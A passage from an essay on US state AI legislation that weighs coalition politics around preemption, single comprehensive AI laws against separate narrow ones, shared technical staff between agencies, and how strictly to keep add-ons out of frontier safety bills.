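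AI-safety groups had joined child-safety organisations, unions and populists to defeat the moratorium on state laws. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *The Flood* that most of these allies "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety". When the June draft offered roughly that deal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements attacked preemption and did not mention the draft's safety rules. Leicht liked the draft, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the episode fits the theory of vote trading. Groups that want other things from AI policy will not support a frontier bill without getting something in return, and may fight one that sets back their own goals.

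Leicht's earlier essay, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, considers the reverse, which is joining displaced workers to pass omnibus bills that help both sides. He notes that this could put off officials who care about security and distrust left-wing labour politics. He therefore proposes that different organisations pursue different alliances, so that one group's failure would not discredit the rest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that everyday concerns such as job losses may be what gets extreme risks onto the agenda, despite a related fear that they would push those risks out of legislation altogether.

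Separate bills are also less consistent, as the chatbot laws show. A lawyer quoted by Gross said a single framework has the advantage of setting the same terms and obligations for everyone, though he thought narrower laws might be clearer about particular parts of the industry. Legislators can recover some consistency by copying definitions, as the three frontier states did, but gaps are harder to avoid. A broad law applies immediately to a new use of AI in housing or education, while legislators relying on narrow laws may take years to cover it.

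Separate agencies would also need separate technical staff, who are scarce. A Lawfare essay argues that present and future harms call for mostly complementary rules, with oversight at every stage from a model's design to its use, and that lawmakers don't have to choose between them. The duties overlap less than this implies, since a bias test for a hiring tool reveals almost nothing about weapons risks. But people who know how to examine a model could work on both problems. A state might do best to write separate laws and let the agencies share one technical team.

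### A preference about form

A legislator who accepts the everything-bagel complaint should make each duty in an AI law serve the law's purpose and impose expensive duties on few firms. Before adding a law, the legislator should also check what the firms it would cover already have to do. These principles count against Texas's HB 1709 and the 34 extra sections of the Great American AI Act. They count against Colorado's original act only because of the number of firms it covered, and they would allow a well-drafted law on biased hiring.

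Abundance arguments don't determine which harms deserve a law. To decide that, a legislator needs to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, whether existing law already deals with it, and whether the damage can be repaired afterwards. Irreversible damage is a strong reason to act early against catastrophes, and the weakness of after-the-fact lawsuits is a reason to act early against hidden discrimination, but neither reason comes from abundance thinking.

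One of Klein's ideas does distinguish frontier safety from hiring bias. He thought that adding goals to a project was most dangerous when the project could only succeed or fail, as with an industry that must compete with Taiwan. Preventing a catastrophe is somewhat like that. Removing half the bias from an employer's hiring helps many people, but a developer that prevents one of two disasters has still allowed the other. The comparison isn't exact, because lowering the chance of a disaster is also a matter of degree. Still, it gives legislators a reason to be especially strict about add-ons in a frontier law, since these could distract a regulator from the one report that mattered. It isn't a reason to pass the frontier law first or to leave the hiring law unwritten.
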